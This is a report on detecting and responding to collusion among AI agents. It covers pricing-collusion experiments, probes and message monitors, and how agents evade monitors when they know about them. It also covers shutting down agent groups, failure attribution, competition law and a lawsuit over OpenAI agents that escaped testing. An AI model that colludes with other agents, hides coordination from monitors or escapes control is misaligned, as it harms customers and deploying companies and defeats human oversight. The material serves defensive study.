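The last two scores, competency and reliability, show whether the litmus score is meaningful. A model that charges high prices but has a low competency score may simply be bad at pricing, like the GPT agents whose prices drifted above the monopoly price in Lee's markets. If its reliability score is low, repeating the test could produce a different result.

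Fish and colleagues tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The newer ones generally had higher reliability and competency scores, so their litmus scores should be more meaningful. Another test in the set measures a model's patience, which is also relevant to pricing because patient agents kept prices higher in the experiments by Keppo and co-authors.

A good score doesn't show that a company's own agent won't collude, because the agent will have a different prompt and different information. Fish and colleagues tried 36 rewordings of the patience test and found little effect on its score, but rewording a prompt could still affect collusion. In other pricing experiments, a single sentence about lower prices has changed the outcome. The test is therefore more useful for choosing between models than for approving an agent.

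### What an organisation can monitor

Once the agents are in use, there are five main sources of evidence about them.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as orders, approvals and price changes | What each agent did and when | Why it did it |
| Messages and shared files | Open suggestions, requests and assignments | Tacit collusion, and any channel that nobody logs |
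| Stated reasoning | Plans, doubts and sometimes an openly described scheme | Influences that the agent doesn't mention |
| Internal model states | Signs of a collusive goal that the agent hasn't written down | Collusion unlike the examples used to train the detector |
| Patterns across the group | Coordination that looks normal in each agent's own record | Who started it, and whether it has an innocent explanation |

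Actions are the best place to start, because most systems already log them and they don't depend on what an agent writes. The same logs show most group patterns. For example, a reviewing agent might reject 8% of orders from most purchasing agents but only 1% from one. Over 500 orders from that agent, that is 5 rejections instead of the expected 40. The purchasing agent may just be better at its job, so someone should check a sample of its approved orders. An unusual number of orders just below the £10,000 limit would be another reason to check.

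Group-level monitoring also depends on knowing which records belong together. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) cites a study by Makins and co-authors in which several copies of a model divided an attack between them. Monitors that checked one copy at a time missed the attack unless the defender knew which copies were connected. A register of shared channels and delegations provides this information.

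Reading agents' messages worked poorly as a way to find collusion in Mohsin and Rahman's experiments. They simulated committees of three to eight agents, which talked for four rounds and then voted between two options. In 1,000 of the discussions, one or more agents had secret instructions to push the option that the evidence did not support. Two language models read the public discussion before the vote and judged whether each agent was secretly coordinating. When set to flag 1% of honest discussions, one model caught 10% of the attempts and the other caught 25%.

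Monitors that were better at reading the public messages would not have helped much, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the bad option in public before the vote. The colluders made their plans in a private channel that the monitors couldn't read. A company that runs all the agents itself should be able to detect more collusion, because it can also log the private channels it knows about. Agents may also signal to each other in ways that someone reading their messages would not notice.

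A company that uses a language model to read its agents' messages should compare the model's judgements with people's on a sample of those messages. Reid and colleagues recommend repeating this comparison whenever the agents, their tasks or their connections change.

### Why reasoning may not reveal price collusion

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a company could search it for signs of collusion. Lee and Park examined whether this would work for pricing agents. They ran nine models in a market with two sellers, and eight of them in a market with three, for 300 rounds each. Their collusion score is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. They also compared the influences each agent cited in its reasoning with the factors that statistically predicted its behaviour. The table shows the four models that earned more than the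 competitive profit.

| Model | Collusion score, two sellers | Collusion score, three sellers | Match between stated and actual influences, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

Across nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between how accurate the agents' reasoning was and how much they colluded. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what influenced it, yet it set prices well above the competitive level. An auditor looking for agents whose reasoning didn't match their behaviour would probably have missed it.

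The Claude models' reasoning often contained explicit cooperative aims, and the models then priced accordingly, so an auditor who read the reasoning could have noticed. The open models never used cooperative language, including Mistral 7B, whose profits were slightly above the competitive level. An auditor's findings would therefore depend heavily on the model.

Lee and Park conclude that reading agents' reasoning can't be the only safeguard, and their results support that. Their title makes the stronger claim that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion, but they didn't test this directly by measuring how many collusive runs a reader would catch. Their measure of intent is also crude. It counts a price as cooperative only if it is above the rival's previous price, so two agents that both hold the same high price count as neutral. The three-seller results come from only six runs per model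 and vary a lot between runs, so the ranking of the models may not be reliable.

Lee and Park also recommend auditing outcomes, for example by checking whether prices stay above the competitive level. This requires data on the whole market, and it may not show which agent is responsible. It is sensible to use prices and profits to detect possible collusion, and the agents' reasoning to investigate it.

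### Detecting collusion inside the model

Researchers can record a language model's internal activity as a long list of numbers while the model writes. A probe is a simple classifier that learns which patterns in those numbers distinguish one kind of behaviour from another. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which had instructions to collude.

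The probe scores each agent, and the monitor combines the scores into a judgement about the group. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If four agents score 3.1, 2.9, 0.2 and 0.0, the first method gives 3.1 and the second gives 3.0 − 0.1 = 2.9. The second method measures how much one pair stands out, but it assumes that exactly two agents are colluding. No method was best for every model and task.

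Rose and colleagues report their results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. All four models reached 1.00 on committees like the ones used for training. In unfamiliar settings, such as code review and news writing, the best method caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. That figure is rough because these settings had only 36 honest runs, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate.

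The probe could also have reached its perfect score just by detecting the instructions to collude, which all the colluding agents and none of the honest ones had received. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions but refused. A probe trained in the same way as Rose and colleagues' could not distinguish the colluders from the refusers (AUROC 0.46).

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, including refusers among its honest examples. It caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it also flagged 59% of the discussions in which agents had received the instructions and not acted on them. When they removed the instructions from the model's input, the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

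They also trained a probe on agents that had all received the same invitation to collude and could decide whether to accept, so the probe could not rely on differences in their instructions. It caught 45% of collusion attempts. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private. More training examples did not help.

In unintended collusion, nobody has instructed the agents to collude, so the 45% is more relevant than the 86%. Even 45% may be optimistic, because someone had still suggested the scheme to the agents in that test. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to agents that had started colluding without any suggestion, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

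Rose and colleagues had slightly better results in a similar test. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software bug stopped them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by accepting work anyway, though Rose and colleagues note that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement instead. Three of the five detection methods did no better than guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73.

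The two studies seem to disagree about whether such agents talk about what they are doing. In Rose and colleagues' study, a language model found that the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 rounds. Mohsin and Rahman found that a simple word-counting program detected collusion with an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents colluded openly in their messages. Mohsin and Rahman used recordings from the original study by Shi and co-authors, while Rose and colleagues ran the set-up again and searched only the agents' explanations and later reflections. The agents may have been open with each other but said nothing about it in their explanations. If so, a company should read the agents' messages to one another before relying on their reports.

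Probes need access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't have when they use a closed model over the internet. A company that runs an open model, or buys a monitor from someone who does, could ask four questions based on Mohsin and Rahman's checks:

- Did the test include agents that received the same instructions but behaved honestly, and agents that coordinated for legitimate reasons?
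- Did the monitor have to raise the alarm before the outcome was known? A rule that just looked for votes for the bad option had an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote and caught nothing before it.
- What share of attempts does the monitor catch at a false-alarm rate the company can afford?
- Has anyone set the alarm threshold using the company's own honest agents? Thresholds meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% and 4.0% when Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe between committee votes and code review.

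Agents that know about the monitor may also be harder to catch. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, detection fell from 87% to 71% when agents knew that a monitor was reading their internal states, and to 55% when the colluders also had instructions to evade it. Most of the drop occurred because scores fell for all agents, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it.

### Why most alarms can be false

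Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. A group of 450 agents contains about 100,000 pairs. Suppose 10 of those pairs are colluding, and a test catches 95% of colluding pairs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. The table compares testing every pair with testing only 200 pairs that must stay independent, chosen from the interaction map, assuming they include all 10 colluding pairs.

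| | All 100,000 pairs | 200 selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding pairs flagged | 10 × 95% = 9.5 | 10 × 95% = 9.5 |
| Honest pairs flagged | 99,990 × 1% = 999.9 | 190 × 1% = 1.9 |
| Total flagged | about 1,009 | about 11 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 83% |

Both approaches find the same colluding pairs, but if investigating a pair takes two hours, the first would take one person more than a year and the second about three days.

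The calculation optimistically assumes that all the colluding pairs are on the shorter list. If only five are, the test would flag about seven pairs, 71% of them correctly, and never examine the other five colluding pairs. Testing a random sample of pairs from outside the list would give some idea of how often the list misses colluding pairs.

It also assumes a better detector than anyone has demonstrated for uninstructed collusion. With 45% detection, the test would flag about six of the 200 pairs, and 70% of those alarms would be real, but it would miss more than half of the colluding pairs. If the false-alarm rate rose to 4%, the share of real alarms would fall to 56% even with 95% detection.

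Repeating the test creates more false alarms. Checking the 200 pairs weekly would produce about 1.9 false alarms each time, or 99 a year. Rose and colleagues describe how to avoid this by accumulating evidence about each pair instead of judging each week separately.

Suppose honest pairs show a suspicious pattern in 10% of weeks and colluding pairs in 40%. Each pair starts with a score of 1. A suspicious week multiplies the score by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and an ordinary week multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67. The company investigates when the score reaches 100. An honest pair then has at most a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts, so the 190 honest pairs should produce no more than about two false alarms.

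This method can be slow to detect collusion. Four suspicious weeks in a row would take the score to 256, but a typical colluding pair would need about 15 weeks to reach 100. The guarantee also depends on honest pairs really showing the pattern in only 10% of weeks. Rose and colleagues have worked out the theory but have not yet tested it on agents.

### Telling collusion from correlated behaviour

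Changing what one agent does and watching the others can show whether an alarm reflects coordination or correlated behaviour. Rose and colleagues apply the same idea in their stricter definition of collusion, which counts a harmful action only if removing some communication between the agents would stop it. They treat observing another agent's past actions as communication, so the definition can include tacit collusion. In practice they use a weaker definition, because researchers can't always rerun events with one thing changed.

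A company with a closed copy of its system can test whether one agent is responding to another. Suppose two pricing agents both charge high prices. The tester runs the copy for 100 simulated days and, on 50 of them chosen at random, overrides the first agent and cuts its price by 10%. The tester keeps costs, demand and news the same for the second agent. If the second agent cuts its own price after 40 of the 50 overridden days and after only 5 of the other 50, it is responding to the first. If it does so after 6 of the overridden days and 5 of the others, the similar prices probably come from a shared model or a shared signal. The days are chosen at random because otherwise something else might change at the same time as the first agent's price.

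A response to a price cut doesn't prove collusion, since ordinary competitors also react to price cuts. The tester can next hold the first agent's price high and let the second agent see that it never changes. If the second agent then undercuts, the threat of retaliation was probably keeping its price up. If the second agent doesn't undercut, it may be following a learned pattern or setting prices badly.

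The same method works inside a company. To test the order-splitting agents, the tester can send the reviewing agent identical split orders under the name of an unfamiliar purchasing agent. In a separate test, the tester can block the notes that pass between the reviewing agent and the original purchasing agent.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer approves split orders from anyone | A fault in the reviewer | Its instructions or model |
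| It approves them only from its usual partner | The two have adapted to each other | The pairing, or what the reviewer can see about the sender |
| The splitting stops when the notes stop | Coordination through the notes | Access to that channel |

Agents running on copies of the same model might keep prices high because each predicts that the other will do the same. Changing one agent's price might not reveal this. The tester could instead tell one agent that its rival runs on a different model and see whether that agent changes its price.

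Some organisations will have only logs. Lee and Park used a standard statistical test that checks whether one agent's past prices help to predict another's next price better than the second agent's own past prices do alone. The test works only if no hidden factor drives both agents' prices. Suppose two agents use the same cost data, and one updates its price at 09:00 and the other at 09:05. The first agent's price would predict the second's almost perfectly, even if neither agent had seen the other's prices.

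The test can also miss collusion that has become stable. In a typical three-seller run, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, showed only one of the six possible links between sellers. GPT-5 showed all six in five of its six runs. One plausible reason is that agents rarely change a price once they have settled on it, so the test has little to detect unless someone deliberately changes a price.

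Lee and Park warn that agents may adapt their reasoning if they notice a test. In a live market, raising a price to see whether a rival follows could also look like an invitation to collude. A company should run these experiments in simulation where possible and get legal advice before trying them on real competitors.

### When reviewers can't keep up

Under this monitoring, agents can produce cases for review faster than people can read them. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and list it among the risks that arise even when one organisation controls every agent. Actions and messages increase with the number of agents, and the explanation for any one decision may be spread across several agents' records.

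Delays become serious before the reviewers reach full capacity. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a simple model of a queue gives the average time from arrival to decision as

1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour).

If a reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour, a case takes half an hour on average from arrival to decision when 8 arrive an hour, and two hours when 9.5 arrive. At 10 or more, the backlog keeps growing. In practice, the reviewer will probably start approving cases without reading them properly, so the backlog will look fine even though the reviewer is overloaded.

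A company needs to measure the quality of reviews as well as the review queue. Useful measures include the age of the oldest case, the time spent on each decision, the share of cases approved, and how often a second reviewer disagrees. A reviewer who usually approves five-document cases within twenty seconds is not reading the documents properly.

For a more direct check, the company can seed errors by adding cases with known problems to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 45 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 79% and 96%. The seeded errors should resemble the agents' real mistakes, and the system must block the seeded cases from going further even if a reviewer approves them.

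A test for collusion has to plant a problem that spans several records. A reviewer who sees one £9,000 order at a time cannot tell that five of them make up a £45,000 purchase. If reviewers catch 90% of single faulty orders but none of the split purchases, the company has to show them related orders together, because reading each order more carefully won't help.

When reviewers fall behind, hiring more of them may not be enough. Reid and colleagues recommend relying more on automatic limits and controls that can grow with the number of agents. A company can also slow the agents to a pace its reviewers can match, or have people examine every high-risk case and only a random sample of the rest. Raising the alarm threshold also reduces the number of cases to review, but the company will then miss more collusion and should estimate how much.

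Reviewers also need to be able to trace a problem to its source. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues propose planting one wrong figure in a sales forecast and letting the purchasing, production and delivery agents act on it. A manager sees the strange plans that result, and the testers measure how long it takes to trace them to the wrong figure. If that takes two days and the company pays its suppliers within one, the manager will find the error only after the company has paid.

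## Stopping a group of agents, tracing the cause and deciding who is liable

A company that can't trace a problem before money leaves its accounts has to stop the agents first and find the cause afterwards. But a hasty shutdown can erase the evidence and leave some of the agents running.

### The order of the response

In most incidents, the company should take five steps in this order:

1. Preserve the records. The company copies logs, messages, shared files, instructions and agents' notes to a place the agents can't write to, and turns off automatic deletion. It pauses the agents if the platform allows this, because an agent's working memory often disappears when its program ends.
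2. Cut the shared channel. Blocking access is better than deleting the contents. This comes before the next step because an agent that loses a permission may ask another agent to act for it.
3. Suspend permissions. The company cancels the agents' tokens and also blocks the agents at each service, since some services accept a token until it expires.
4. Stop the supervising agents and everything they started.
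5. Restore a known good state. The company returns files, instructions and notes to a version from before the problem began, and restarts the agents a few at a time.

The first step, copying the records, should take minutes because the company can read them later. If money or data is already leaving, the company should block the transfer before doing anything else. Blocking payments at the payment service destroys no evidence.

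After cutting a channel between agents, the company has to watch for a substitute, since OpenAI's agents built a new message board within days of losing the old one. It also needs to know whose agents are involved. If an agent belongs to a supplier, the company can block its access but needs the supplier to stop it, so the company should have the right phone number at the supplier before an incident.

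### Why sub-agents can outlive their supervisor

A sub-agent usually runs as a separate program with its own token and its own copy of the task. Stopping the supervisor ends its own loop but may not signal the sub-agents to stop. If a supervisor started five agents and each of those started four more, stopping the supervisor could leave 25 agents running, with nothing collecting their results.

Stopping the sub-agents first can also fail, because the supervisor may treat them as crashed and start replacements. The company should therefore first remove the group's permission to start agents. It can then stop the supervisor and everything listed under it, including scheduled jobs and any service that restarts failed programs. Afterwards, it should check login records and model bills for activity from agents missing from the list.

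A company can prepare to stop a group of agents by giving sub-agents short leases on their access. For example, each agent's access could expire unless the agent above it renews the lease every five minutes. If a supervisor with five sub-agents stops, they lose access within five minutes and the twenty agents below them within ten, even if nobody has a list of them. The authorisation server has to enforce the lease, because an agent might ignore an instruction to stop. But an accidental crash of the supervisor would also halt useful work halfway through.

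### One agent, one link or the whole group

| What to stop | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The others behave normally without it | Another agent has already copied the behaviour |
| One link | Each agent behaves normally alone or with other partners | The agents have a second route |
| The whole group | The behaviour has spread, the links are unknown, or the harm is hard to reverse | Useful work stops, including work that other systems depend on |

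The choice depends on how confident the company is in its diagnosis. Suppose stopping one link costs £1,000 an hour in delays, stopping the whole group costs £4,000, and the misconduct costs £10,000 an hour if it continues. If cutting the link works with probability p, its expected cost per hour is

1,000 + (1 − p) × 10,000.

This is less than £4,000 only if p is above 0.7. A company that has just discovered the problem will rarely be that sure, so it will often be right to stop the whole group and restart parts of it as the evidence improves.

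### Two agents that excuse each other

Suppose a company's purchasing agent must get three quotes for any order above £5,000, unless the approval agent grants an exception. The approval agent must have a complete file before it releases an order, unless the purchasing agent confirms that the missing document is on its way. Each agent can excuse the other from a rule. Normally, 8 in 200 orders involve exceptions. One Tuesday at 10:00, the monitoring system shows that 60 of the last 200 orders involved exceptions, and that each agent had granted nearly every request from the other.

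1. At 10:02, the company holds all unpaid orders with exceptions. There are 45, and the other 15 have already gone through.
2. By 10:10, it has copied the order history, the exception notes and both agents' instructions and memory.
3. It blocks the field where the agents write exception notes. Both agents had followed the rules when they worked with human colleagues, which suggests that the link between them is the problem.
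4. It suspends both agents' power to grant exceptions and the approval agent's power to release orders. Staff take over the approvals.
5. It stops the approval agent, along with three document-checking agents that the approval agent had started. One of those could still have marked files as complete. The purchasing agent continues to draft orders but can't submit them.
6. It finds that the pattern began 12 days earlier and restores both agents' notes from the day before. It also removes the suspect orders from the history that the agents can read, and keeps a copy for investigators.

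Restoring the software doesn't recover the money for the 15 paid orders, so people have to review each order and negotiate with suppliers where necessary. Before restarting the approval agent, the company should have a person, or software that checks the facts, decide on exceptions. Otherwise the agents could start granting each other exceptions again.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

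Investigators usually look for a decisive error, meaning a mistake that would have prevented the failure if someone had corrected it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this formally. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. If agent i made a mistake at step t, the investigator replaces that action with a correct one and lets the later steps change accordingly. The mistake is decisive if

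Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

In the example, suppose the purchasing agent falsely described a furniture company as the only supplier of office chairs, the approval agent accepted this without checking, and the organisation overpaid. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the purchasing agent made the decisive error because its mistake came first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the approval agent because they consider a failure recoverable until the agent responsible for catching an error misses it. Both answers are useful, since the organisation probably needs to fix both agents, but an incident report should state which definition it uses.

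Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the decisive error automatically. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was to read the whole log at once, which was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the step was to go through the log step by step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, barely better than random guessing at about 12%.

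Newer results are better:

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, hand-built systems | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, automatically generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |

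The last two rows come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which used Zhang and colleagues' failures. The method traces backwards from the visible failure through the information each step used. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. A model then judges which correction would have prevented the failure. The improvement over the best earlier method is small in absolute terms, about two more correct steps among 58 hand-built cases. Chen and colleagues used a different set of 220 failures and gave the model the right answer to each task, so their rows aren't directly comparable with the others.

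Chen and colleagues' comparison matters most to a company deciding what to log. Adding each agent's inputs and configuration to the record of its outputs raised the share of correctly identified steps from 17% to 30%. For every step, the company therefore needs to keep:

- the time, the order of the step and the identity of the agent;
- everything the agent received, including messages and retrieved files;
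- what it produced, and the raw record of any tool it used;
- the model, instructions and permissions in force at that moment.

Even with these records, the automatic methods identify the wrong step at least half the time, so investigators should use them only to decide where to look first. Zhang and colleagues found the methods more reliable across many failures than for a single failure. In the hand-built system, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures.

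It is unclear how well any of this transfers to collusion. The benchmarks contain agents that failed at a task while acting one at a time. Colluding agents may complete every task, as the purchasing and approval agents did, and many may act at once.

### When no single step is decisive

Suppose the two agents granted 40 unjustified exceptions, each costing the company £1,000, and the company counts a loss above £10,000 as a failure. Correcting any one exception would only reduce the loss from £40,000 to £39,000, and someone would have to correct at least 30 to prevent the failure. No single exception is decisive, so a search for the earliest decisive error would find nothing.

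Experts also disagree about where a failure began. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one expert marked 56.1%. The experts often had different ideas of what the agents should have done instead. The paper argues that earlier tests underrated language models by accepting only one answer. It recommends asking models from different families and ranking the steps by how many models choose them.

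For repeated misconduct, testing a condition is more useful than testing a single step. The company can replay the 12 days in a closed copy of its system with and without the exception notes, as in the earlier tests for collusion. If the agents excuse each other much more often with the notes, the notes are a cause, even if a different order starts the pattern each time. The company can then identify the link and the rule that allowed it in the incident report, rather than attributing everything to one agent's action.

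### Why competition law looks for an agreement

The purchasing and approval agents mainly harmed their own company. If a vendor supplied them, the contract will largely decide whether the company can recover its loss. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that in most such contracts the vendor still promises that a system will behave as specified, a promise that is hard to apply to an agent that chose its own method.

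Competition law becomes relevant when agents of different companies coordinate. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a claimant must show some form of agreement. The EU's Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", where companies replace competition with cooperation without a full agreement, but these still require some contact between the companies. Under both laws, a company may observe its rivals' public prices and respond to them. The US Supreme Court wrote in *Brooke Group* (1993) that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful.

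Courts require an agreement because it separates conduct that a company can avoid from ordinary adaptation to a market. A petrol station that matches the price across the road may be competing or colluding, and its price would look the same either way. A judge can order companies to stop talking to each other, but can't easily order one to ignore a price it can see.

Pricing agents fit this rule badly because they can produce the effect of a cartel without the communication that courts look for. How the law would treat them depends on how they coordinated:

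| Situation | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Managers agree to let their agents match prices | An ordinary cartel carried out with software |
| A vendor combines rivals' private data and recommends prices to them | Possibly unlawful, depending on what the rivals knew and agreed |
| Agents exchange messages about prices without instructions | Unsettled, though the companies would be at serious risk |
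| Agents only observe and respond to public prices | Usually lawful |

Lawyers call the vendor case a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The vendor is the hub, its clients are the spokes, and an understanding among the clients is the rim. *Agentic AI* (Suarez, Berger and colleagues, 2025) describes five manufacturers that each ask the same agent for the most profitable price. The agent uses all five companies' data, perhaps without any of them knowing. Under US law, there is traditionally no violation without a rim, so the manufacturers' ignorance could protect them even if customers pay more.

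### How the law stands in late 2026

In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and three other regulators warned about the problem in a joint paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, but did not propose a new rule. According to Lewis Silkin, the paper cites the research on price collusion in simulated markets, but treats existing rules as adequate and includes a disclaimer that it is not a statement of policy. Lewis Silkin sees a tension here, because some of the harms differ from anything those rules were designed for.

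The CMA had also published guidance for businesses using agents earlier that month, and Lewis Silkin warns that the regulator could use new powers to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Because those powers concern consumer law, they would apply more easily to an agent that misled customers about a price than to one that quietly matched a rival's price.

EU rules are clearer about who is liable for an agent once there is collusion. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or consultant under a company's control, so the company can't escape liability by blaming the software. Vendors are also at risk. Suarez and colleagues cite *AC-Treuhand*, in which the EU courts upheld a fine on a consultancy that helped run a cartel without selling in the market. But neither the guidelines nor that case makes tacit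 collusion without contact unlawful.

US federal action has focused on shared data. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, which it had sued in 2024. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and could train its models on competitors' private data only if it was at least a year old. Sharing a vendor is not enough for liability. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing software. The claim did not rest on the hotels pooling confidential data.

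California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. Complaints no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action, so more cases should reach the stage where claimants can obtain a company's records.

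The definition doesn't limit competitors' data to private data, so it might cover two sellers that use the same pricing agent and feed it each other's public prices. But they would break these provisions only if there was an agreement or coercion. AB 325 therefore makes shared pricing software riskier without prohibiting tacit collusion. New York has gone further for rented homes. A law signed there in October 2025 restricts landlords' knowing or reckless use of software that combines several owners' data to recommend rents.

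### Whether intent should matter

Making a company liable for its agents' collusion, whatever it intended, would close some of these gaps. The company chose the model, wrote the instructions and keeps the extra profit, while its customers can't see how the agent sets prices. A rule based on intent also rewards a company for never testing its agent, because that leaves no evidence that it knew about the problem. And the law can influence an agent only through the people who deploy it.

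The main objection is that a high price depends on at least two sellers, so a company that changed nothing might become liable because a rival changed its model. Courts would also have to decide what the competitive price was, which is easy in a simulation but hard in a market with changing costs and demand. Some agents overcharge because they are bad at pricing. A company afraid of liability might also stop responding to rivals, even when responding would lower prices.

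These objections are much weaker for agents that break into a system or falsify a record, because nobody has to calculate a competitive price to recognise the harm. Strict responsibility seems reasonable in those cases. For tacit price collusion, a duty to take reasonable precautions is probably better. A company would be liable if it deployed a pricing agent without testing it alongside rivals' agents, or ignored a lasting rise in its margins that costs did not explain. Companies would then no longer benefit from failing to check what their agents do, though regulators would have to specify what counts as adequate testing.

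### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents acted in coordination over about two and a half days, and calls it "OpenAI's attack". The case may show how a court treats harm that many agents caused together.

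The state bases its case on OpenAI's own conduct, rather than on what the agents intended or which of them started the attack. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, removed protections that its public products have, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. If this approach succeeds, a claimant may be able to establish liability from the company's own decisions, without finding a decisive step among hundreds of agents.

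A central dispute will probably be over what OpenAI could have foreseen. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI might reply that it could have expected one agent to escape but not hundreds to organise themselves. The court may not need to separate the two, since better isolation could have prevented both. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a statement in which OpenAI said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also objected that the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". That objection may help OpenAI argue that it followed normal industry practice, but it also suggests that the risk was known.

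The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to provide full details. In its complaint, the state contrasts this with 27 publicly disclosed incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, surrender of related profits, and a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty could vary widely depending on how the court counts violations. With two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $3.5 million if it counted 700 agents. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement,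 and a million recipients would raise the maximum to $5 billion.

The case might still leave the broader question open. A court could rule against OpenAI only for misleading the public, or the parties could settle. California also hasn't pleaded negligence or strict liability, both of which appear in Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Even a clear victory for California would concern a developer that tested hacking agents with reduced safeguards, so it would apply less directly to an ordinary company whose approved purchasing agents began excusing each other from the rules.
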